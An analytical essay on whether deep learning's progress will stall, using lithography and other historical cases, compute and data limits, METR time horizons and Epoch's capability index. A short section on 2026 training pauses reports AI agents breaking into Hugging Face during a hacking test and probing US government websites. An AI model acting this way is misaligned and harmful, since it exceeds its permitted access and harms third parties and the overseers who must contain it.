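The limit on lenses came partly from chip makers, who wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution as a margin of error. If k₁ is 1.0, the wavelength cancels out and the largest allowable numerical aperture is 0.5/3, or 0.167.

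| Case | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligners of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 microns |
| Limit predicted around 1978 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| With larger lenses | 240 nm | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| With better resists and process control as well | 240 nm | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The last row is six times finer than the predicted limit, at the same wavelength. Three things that experts had taken as fixed had changed:

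- **Components.** The dominant aligners of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which were hard to take beyond an aperture of 0.167. Aligners with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon greatly improved the lenses in the early 1980s.
- **Users' needs.** Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus only equal to the resolution. This raised the largest allowable aperture to 0.5.
- **Complementary technologies.** Better resists and tighter production control cut k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research settings.

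The Rayleigh criterion itself held throughout. The experts' mistake was to treat the current values of its terms as permanent.

The rivals also had to meet a higher standard every year. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 an X-ray aligner needed to reach 0.1 microns to replace optical machines. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

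By 1994, experts had revised their estimate of the optical limit to about 0.2 microns, which implied that optical machines would be replaced within three or four years. Seven years later, *Limits of Lithography* (2001) noted that no rival had yet succeeded, largely because improving optical machines had always cost less than replacing them. Machines that use 193-nanometre light now print features of about 40 nanometres in a single exposure, a fifth of the 1994 limit. Chip makers did not begin mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength, until around 2019. The early forecasters were right that the industry would need such wavelengths, but they expected this about 30 years too soon.

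### Why a technology's stage of life does not reveal its limit

Some theorists of innovation thought an engineer could work out a technology's limit from its physics and its stage in its life cycle. Henderson shows why this looks convincing in hindsight. Progress in optical lithography had become slower and more expensive, as an S-curve implies. If X-ray lithography had replaced it on schedule, historians could have explained its end as the inevitable result of the Rayleigh criterion. But the same curve would have seemed to explain an end in 1985 or in 1995, so it could not have been used to predict either.

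She also argues that a belief in limits can be self-fulfilling. Companies that expect a technology to stall move their money to its rivals, and the technology then improves more slowly. Competition sometimes revives an old technology, too. Home iceboxes improved dramatically once they had to compete with electric refrigerators, and so did gas lighting once it had to compete with Edison's electric light.

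Henderson chose optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so her study cannot show how often experts misjudge a limit. But it does show how to examine a claimed limit, by listing the quantities the limit depends on and asking which of them someone could change. For deep learning, those quantities include the price of chips, the supply of data and the amount customers will pay.

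### A cost forecast for image recognition

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used 1,058 research papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks to estimate how much more computing power each improvement had needed. Their forecast turned out to depend most on what customers would pay. They repeated the argument for a wider audience in a 2021 IEEE Spectrum article, "Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns".

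They assumed that the computing power needed grows as a fixed power of performance:

computing power ∝ (1/error rate)^α

In theory α could be as low as 4, in which case halving the error rate would take 16 times as much computing power. For ImageNet, the image-recognition test that AlexNet won, they estimated an α of about 14 from the hardware used in training. Cutting the error rate from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% would then take 2.3^14, or roughly 100,000, times as much computing power. They put the cost at $100 billion, compared with about $1 million for the existing system.

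The exact figure is not very reliable, because an exponential curve fitted the data about as well and gave a cost of $10^19, around 100,000 times the world's yearly economic output. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay either sum. They predicted that deep learning would soon have to become far more efficient or give way to other methods, and that otherwise its performance would stagnate.

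The narrow forecast has held up reasonably well. Google's CoCa model brought the ImageNet error rate down to 9% in 2022, still well above 5%. The broader expectation that costs would soon hold deep learning back did not come true in the years that followed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the computing power used to train leading models was still growing about fourfold a year (roughly a thousandfold every five years), mainly because companies were buying more chips.

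Thompson and colleagues were right that progress depended heavily on computing power, but they underestimated how much companies would spend. They priced each benchmark separately, and few customers would pay billions of dollars for slightly better photo labels, but a large language model can spread its training cost over many uses. They also estimated that three years of improvements in algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. At that pace, algorithms alone would have taken 15 years to supply the 100,000-fold gain, so the increased spending mattered too.

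### An expert panel's doubts

AI100 is a Stanford-based project that asks a panel of researchers to assess the state of AI every five years. The news site ZDNet reported that the panel, in its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), thought the era of deep learning might fade. ZDNet considered this unlikely, partly because Nvidia was earning so much from chips for deep learning.

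Deep learning did not fade in the next five years. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the successor panel credits most of the progress in generative AI since 2021 to more computing power and data. Anyone in 2021 who expected deep learning to end early had therefore underestimated how much further the existing approach could go. The panel also says that few people predicted where AI would be by 2026.

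It also says that scaling is running into constraints on data and computing power, and that developers are turning to reasoning models and using more computing power when models are run. Thompson and colleagues had expected such constraints to arrive sooner. A warning that an era "may" fade is also hard to score if it gives no date or measure of progress, because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

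### A levelling-off curve for METR's data

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, questioned METR's conclusion that this horizon was growing exponentially. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

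The fitted curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the horizon could at most double from the curve's level on that date. The last model in the data came after the midpoint and had a horizon of just under three hours, which put the ceiling below six hours.

Later models passed that ceiling within months. The blogger foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, gives the longest horizon at the time of writing as 12 hours. That is near the limit of what METR could then measure, so the figure is imprecise, but the true horizon would have to be half as long to fit under the curve.

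Ge and colleagues chose their curve by minimising errors measured in minutes, so a ten-minute error counted the same for a model with a four-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon, and the last few models largely determined the result. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the two fits hard to compare. They also say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

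Their paper contains another model, which has not failed in the same way. It treats a language model's ability as the product of two parts, the base model and its reasoning training, each with its own S-curve. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR's chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), so it cannot be used to test the predicted slowdown.

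Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports treating reasoning separately. It finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. But Ge and colleagues' model levels off only because it has no third S-curve. Each new technique of similar importance would add a curve and postpone the plateau. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether such a technique will arrive.

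### Why early data say little about the ceiling

Suppose two technologies both start at a performance of 1. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000, and they follow these logistic curves, where t is the number of years:

A(t) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2.075^(−t))

B(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t))

| Year | Curve A (ceiling 100) | Curve B (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
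| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 45 | 60 |
| 8 | 78 | 204 |
| 12 | 98 | 804 |

For the first four years the curves stay within 5% of each other, although their ceilings differ tenfold. Curve A grows slightly faster at first, which hides that it is already slowing. A forecaster in year 4 whose measurements were accurate only to within 10% could not tell the curves apart. Curve A reaches its midpoint just after year 6, and by then the gap is obvious.

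METR's data have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results, and all four fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, AI would reach a one-month horizon around September 2028, and with one form of accelerating growth, around November 2027. On the fourth curve, which has a ceiling, AI would almost never reach a one-month horizon. The failure of Ge and colleagues' logistic curve therefore rules out one low ceiling but not higher ones, and it is weak evidence that growth will stay exponential.

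### Forecasts that proved right

Some forecasts of a stall did come true. One concerned Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard, who with colleagues at IBM described in 1974 how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, its capacitance also halves, and it uses a quarter of the power even when switching twice as often. Four of the new transistors fit in the space of one old one, so the heat per unit of area stays the same. If the voltage isn't lowered, each smaller transistor switching at the doubled rate uses as much power as the old one, and the heat per unit of area quadruples. Engineers could not lower the voltage indefinitely, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when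 switched off.

In February 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if trends continued, processors would give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005. In October 2004, Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with several processors working side by side. The clock speed of leading desktop chips had risen nearly fortyfold in the previous decade, but it less than doubled over the next two decades. Transistors kept shrinking, however, so a forecast that chips in general would stop improving would have been wrong.

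No processor ever became as hot as Gelsinger described, because Intel changed course. Thompson and colleagues also warned about what would happen if nobody changed course. Such warnings can be sound and still look like failed predictions if people act on them.

Engineers also correctly forecast the limits of piston engines in aircraft. Henderson cites the historian Edward Constant, who described how they did so from basic physics. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, so they approach the speed of sound first, and the propeller then loses efficiency. In 1928 Frank Whittle, a British air force cadet who later helped invent the jet engine, argued in his thesis for flight at 500 miles (800 km) per hour at high altitude, and thought that piston engines and propellers were unlikely to achieve it. In 1939 a piston-engined aircraft reached 469 miles per hour, a record for the type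 that stood for 30 years. Jets had passed 600 miles per hour by the end of 1945, whereas no piston-engined aircraft set a speed record above 500 until the 1980s.

A third case comes from neural networks. Rosenblatt, who designed the perceptron, warned in 1960 that adding connections would soon overburden ordinary computers. Thompson and colleagues report that researchers abandoned much of this work later in the decade because they lacked computing power. The limit lasted for decades, until ordinary processors had become roughly 50,000 times faster and researchers had moved their networks to GPUs. Rosenblatt was right about his own era, and a complementary technology later removed the limit, as in lithography.

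Failed forecasts, like correct ones, could rest on physics, and the lithography experts had an exact formula. The difference was whether engineers could still change the quantities that set the limit. They could build larger lenses and better resists, but they found no comparable way to stop low-voltage transistors leaking or to keep propellers efficient near the speed of sound. This difference is much easier to see afterwards, and in 1978 the people who knew most about lenses believed the science was mature.

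### How lists of failed forecasts mislead

Astral Codex Ten has a "Hall of Fame" of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon. It includes repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten out, and repeated energy forecasts that the growth of solar power would stop. Ge and colleagues' curve ranks first. The list contains only failures, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail. A list of only Gelsinger, Whittle and Rosenblatt would mislead in the opposite direction.

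Counting every forecast would not fully solve the problem, because people make more forecasts about technologies that last longer. Suppose someone announces every year that a technology will stall within five years. If it stalls after 40 years, 35 of the forecasts fail and five succeed. If it stalls after ten years, five fail and five succeed. The forecaster shows the same skill in both cases, and the failure rate depends only on how long the technology lasted. Someone who announced every year that no stall would come within five years would be right 35 times out of 40 in the first case, but would give no warning of the stall.

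A fairer test would choose a set of technologies in advance, take one dated forecast for each, and compare the results with a simple rule such as Gott's formula. The cases here weren't chosen this way, so they don't give a failure rate that applies to today's warnings about deep learning.

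## Current returns and the limits on compute, data and money

If deep learning were stalling, recent measurements of AI systems might already show it. Progress, the rate at which capability rises over time, has to be measured separately from current returns, because rising spending can hide a fall in returns. Progress can also slow while returns hold steady, for example if chip factories can't keep up with demand.

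### Capability before and after reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, so that forecasters can compare models that never took the same tests. For a companion index built from maths problems, Epoch AI gives the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

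where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Both indices set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A point has no meaning outside the scale, so steady growth in the index need not mean steady growth in usefulness.

Epoch AI has measured the recent acceleration in three ways. The first row below comes from its newsletter, the second from its analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, and the third from its comparison of the index with METR's time horizons.

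| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score of any model | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| ECI, non-reasoning and then reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Not given | 40% faster than before | October 2024 |

Progress therefore sped up when reasoning models arrived. On Epoch AI's fitted lines, they started about 4.7 points above other models, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier pace, and then improved more than twice as fast. Claude Fable 5 held the index's record in June 2026. At the earlier pace, models would not have reached its score until 2029.

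Reasoning training's share of this speed-up is less certain. April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, and progress among non-reasoning models also seems to have sped up that year. The top score among them rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 8.8 points in the next nine and a half months, to GPT-4.5. The uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone spans about nine points, so the contrast could be partly noise. Developers also began using more computing power to run models at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate that effect from the effect of reasoning training.

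A forecaster in May 2024 could easily have read those 14 slow months as the start of a stall, but any stall ended within a few months.

Epoch AI tested eight possible growth curves by fitting each to early data and measuring its errors on later data. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for the ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index, although several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models taking WeirdML get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of progress would be hard to detect.

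The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

### How long a stall would take to notice

Epoch AI's trend line reaches 165.3 points on 3 September 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171 for the next record model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 167. Progress was on trend or slightly above it two years after the first reasoning model. This is mild evidence against the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues' two-part model predicts from July 2026, though their model concerned METR's measure.

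The interval is so wide that a stall that began in autumn 2026 could easily be undetectable in the index in December. If no later model had beaten Astra, its score would still have stayed inside the interval until about late January 2027, nearly five months after its release. If progress had continued at half the old rate, the record would have stayed inside for about ten months.

Pauses between records are also normal. No model beat Claude Fable 5 in the nearly three months before Astra, although several companies released strong models.

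### METR's tasks and real research work

METR's time horizon also grew faster after 2023. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate of about 17-fold a year. With its earlier task suite, METR had estimated 109 days, or tenfold a year. The estimates differ because METR changed the tasks, including by increasing from 14 to 31 the number that take a person at least eight hours.

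By February, METR (2026) reported that even the expanded task suite was "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could complete almost all of it. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. When only a few tasks remain unsolved, one success or failure can shift the estimate a great deal, and the measured horizon may stop rising only because the suite has too few hard tasks.

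The horizon also depends on METR's estimates of how long people need for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results to include uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

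Some tenfold increases in the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the easier range between early 2023 and late 2024, so METR's chart probably overstates their progress in those years and understates the acceleration that followed.

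In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

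Records from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so if success rates fall as tasks get longer, the length of task they could complete 35% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

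Results are less favourable at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam calculates from company data that AI completes 80% of real research tasks only if they take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam finds that this 80% horizon grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Benchmarks may therefore miss a slowdown in the work that companies most want to automate, though a few months of data from one company can't establish that there is a slowdown.

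### A faster pace at Anthropic

The strongest claim of a recent acceleration concerns Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research, using internal test scores, staffing and computing data, and interviews with about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

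Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up. At the end of September 2025, its best model on the ECI was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record.

Public data give a similar figure for the industry. The best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026, or 1.4 times as fast. But the uncertainty ranges of individual scores are several points wide, and Epoch AI fits one straight line to the whole period. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with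 Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outside readers cannot examine the basis for that finding.

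### Progress compared with returns

Faster growth in capability shows that returns have risen only if inputs did not speed up by as much. The computing power used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year both before and after reasoning models appeared. If training compute had been the only input, each tenfold increase would have added about 10 ECI points at the earlier rate of capability growth and 23 at the later one, so returns would have more than doubled.

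But training compute was not the only input. Companies also hired researchers, ran more experiments, paid for more training problems and spent more on running models. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company's total research spending can grow faster even if its training runs don't. Returns to training compute have almost certainly risen since 2024, but returns to total spending may have risen, stayed level or fallen.

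According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If productivity had really risen twelvefold and the pace of progress had only doubled, extra research labour would have steeply diminishing returns, with the pace growing roughly as labour to the power 0.28. This calculation is rough because the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and the newest model had been in use only briefly.

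Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour appears to have doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in compute, which counts against the view that computing power already tightly limited research. He also attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so that research effort produced more progress than he had expected. He still thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

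### Where the efficiency gains came from

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. The ECI offers an example. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, scored 111.7, and the much smaller Llama 3-8B scored 116.3 seven months later. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Falcon had 180 billion weights and trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Llama had 8 billion and trained on about 15 trillion. By this rule, Llama needed about a fifth of the computing power. The two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so one pair of models cannot establish a general rate.

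In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given score. They used more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. The computing power needed halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which multiplies efficiency by about 2.8 a year. They also found that growth in computing power contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

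In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these gains to individual inventions. They started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature for less than another tenfold, which left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

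Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Suppose that an older network's prediction error falls with computing power C as C^(−a), and a transformer's as C^(−b), where b is larger than a. To match a transformer trained with C units, the older network needs C^(b/a) units. The transformer's advantage is therefore

C^(b/a − 1)

which keeps growing as C grows. With an invented ratio b/a of 1.2, a millionfold increase in computing power would make the transformer's advantage 16 times larger, without any new invention. After allowing for such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain. The majority came from replacing long short-term memory networks with transformers.

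Given this finding, forecasters should expect efficiency gains that depend on scale to slow when compute growth slows, even if researchers are as inventive as before. And if one design change produced most of a decade's efficiency gains, the smaller improvements made within the transformer era have contributed less than the average rate suggests. Sustaining that rate would then require another advance of similar size, which researchers may be less likely to find if their attention has narrowed.

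Both studies measured how well models predict text, and their data end in 2023. They therefore exclude the gains from reasoning training.

### How far reasoning training can scale

The compute used for reasoning training could grow very quickly at first because companies had used so little. OpenAI reported that o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. In *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI argued that this pace could last only until reasoning training took up a large share of all training compute, perhaps within a year or so, and that it could then grow only as fast as the total.

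Suppose reasoning training starts at 1% of a company's largest feasible run and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest feasible run grows fourfold a year. Reasoning training reaches the size of the largest feasible run after about ten months, and its growth then slows from a thousandfold a year to fourfold.

Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion about returns in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He estimated from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved results about as much as a threefold increase in computing power per answer. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power per answer would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

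Developers can afford to scale up reinforcement learning despite poor returns while it uses only a tiny share of training compute. If that share is 0.01%, scaling reinforcement learning up a thousandfold raises total training compute by only 10%. Once the share reaches half, a further tenfold increase makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning had nearly reached the point where further gains would be very costly.

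If both arguments were right and nothing else changed, progress should have slowed by some point in 2026, but the ECI shows no slowdown up to September. Developers may have found better training problems and methods, had more room to grow than You assumed, or benefited from AI assistance with research. Companies do not publish enough about how they divide their computing power to show which explanation is right. Ord's estimate also came from a few charts for an early model, and a later training method could have a different slope. The good results of 2026 count against an early slowdown but do not show that returns to reasoning training have held up.

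### Power, chips, data and money to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. The table converts these estimates into multiples of the compute used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread across several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
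| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 150,000 to 5 million |

Given all the constraints, Epoch AI thought that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's was feasible. This implied that training runs could keep growing at the recent rate of fourfold a year until late 2029, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Power and chips were the tightest limits. If companies had to train at a single site, the power available would allow a lower range, between 500 and 15,000 times the size of GPT-4's run.

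The wide range for data reflects uncertainty about how useful images, video and AI-generated text will be. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable public stock of text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. Under the usual scaling laws, model size and data grow in equal proportion, so 20 times as much data supports a training run with 400 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer starting from Llama 3.1 would reach that limit in late 2028.

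Running out of text would affect pre-training, the first stage of training, more than reinforcement learning, in which models generate their own attempts at problems. But reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a grader can check, so the limit on data could show up first in tasks that require judgement, where AI is already weaker.

Money may run out before any physical resource does. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and $460 billion in 2034. These figures include chip costs only in proportion to the share of the chips' useful life that each run uses. But a company must first buy the chips and build the data centres, and Epoch AI expected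 the largest runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Whether investors will pay depends on revenue, which Thompson and colleagues misjudged in 2020.

A limit on one input does not always stop progress. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, would be the largest model to use all its weights on every token. New scaling laws had shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Two years later, Meta's largest model of this type had 405 billion weights and was far more capable than PaLM. A chart of model size would have shown a stall, even though developers were using their computing power more efficiently.

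Gwern also said that a financial downturn or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, could slow AI. Companies could make up for a funding delay if hardware kept improving in the meantime, but losing Taiwan's factories could set back chip progress for years. Neither event would be evidence that deep learning had run out of improvements.

### What slower compute growth would do

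Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year. If a shortage of money or power then cuts compute growth to 1.5-fold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold.

Capability tends to rise by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the useful comparison is between the logarithms:

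log₁₀(15) = 1.18 and log₁₀(4.5) = 0.65

Growth falls about 45%, from 1.18 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. If the faster rate corresponds to 14 ECI points a year, the slower one corresponds to about 8, the rate Epoch AI found before April 2024. Under Naam's rule of thumb that five points double the 80% time horizon, the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to eight.

Current returns do not change in this example, since each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds 12 points. The slowdown comes entirely from the supply of inputs. A lasting slowdown would count as a stall, but more money or cheaper chips could reverse it.

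The assumption that efficiency would keep growing threefold is optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the efficiency gain depends on scale, and researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this dependence by making the time horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. In their model, a drop in compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold would slow progress by 75% instead of 45%.

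They applied the model to a projection in which OpenAI's computing power grows more slowly, and found that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation implies. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research. If METR is right about Anthropic, that effect is already substantial and could offset part of the slowdown in compute growth.

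### The training pauses of 2026

Compute growth can also slow because companies choose to pause training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused training of its latest models again after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some riskier forms of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

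These were safety decisions, some of them prompted by the systems' new capabilities, so a slowdown they caused would not show that the paradigm was exhausted. The pauses were also short. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress would leave scores about half a point behind the trend. Three months would leave them 3.5 points behind, still well inside Epoch AI's prediction interval. OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November (thezvi, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

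Safety work can slow progress without a formal pause. OpenAI reports that the research time it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into that work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it.

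A long, coordinated slowdown would make it harder to tell whether returns to deep learning had fallen, because capability would rise more slowly either way and companies might blame safety for a disappointing model. Forecasters would then need to know how much computing power and research effort went into each model, which companies seldom publish in full.

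## Which historical comparison fits deep learning

Deep learning belongs to several classes of technology. It is an AI technique, like expert systems. It is also a base on which companies build successive designs, like the integrated circuit, and it is part of the spread of information technology through the economy. Technologies in these classes have lasted for very different lengths of time, so a forecast depends on which class the forecaster uses.

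Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect all the main theories of probability, although many regard it as a weakness specifically of the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Forecasters often recommend starting from the "outside view", the rate at which similar events have happened before. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that this rate depends on an earlier judgement about which events are similar.

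*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A hospital that predicts recovery times for thousands of patients can check which ways of grouping them predict well. Deep learning is a single case whose outcome is still unknown.

Four tests can narrow the choice of comparison. The past technologies should be about as broad as deep learning. They should have ended in the way being forecast, whether by displacement or by stall. Research effort on them should have grown about as fast as it has for deep learning, because a technology can stop improving for lack of money. And there should be enough cases with separate causes of decline to estimate a meaningful frequency.

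### Technique, platform or part of a revolution

Earlier AI techniques are the closest match in subject. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats deep learning as a paradigm shift within machine learning and dates it from 2013. Most researchers in the field did not expect the shift because they thought deep networks needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and within a few years it was one of the three most influential in machine learning. If an unfashionable method could take over that quickly, another could replace deep learning just as quickly.

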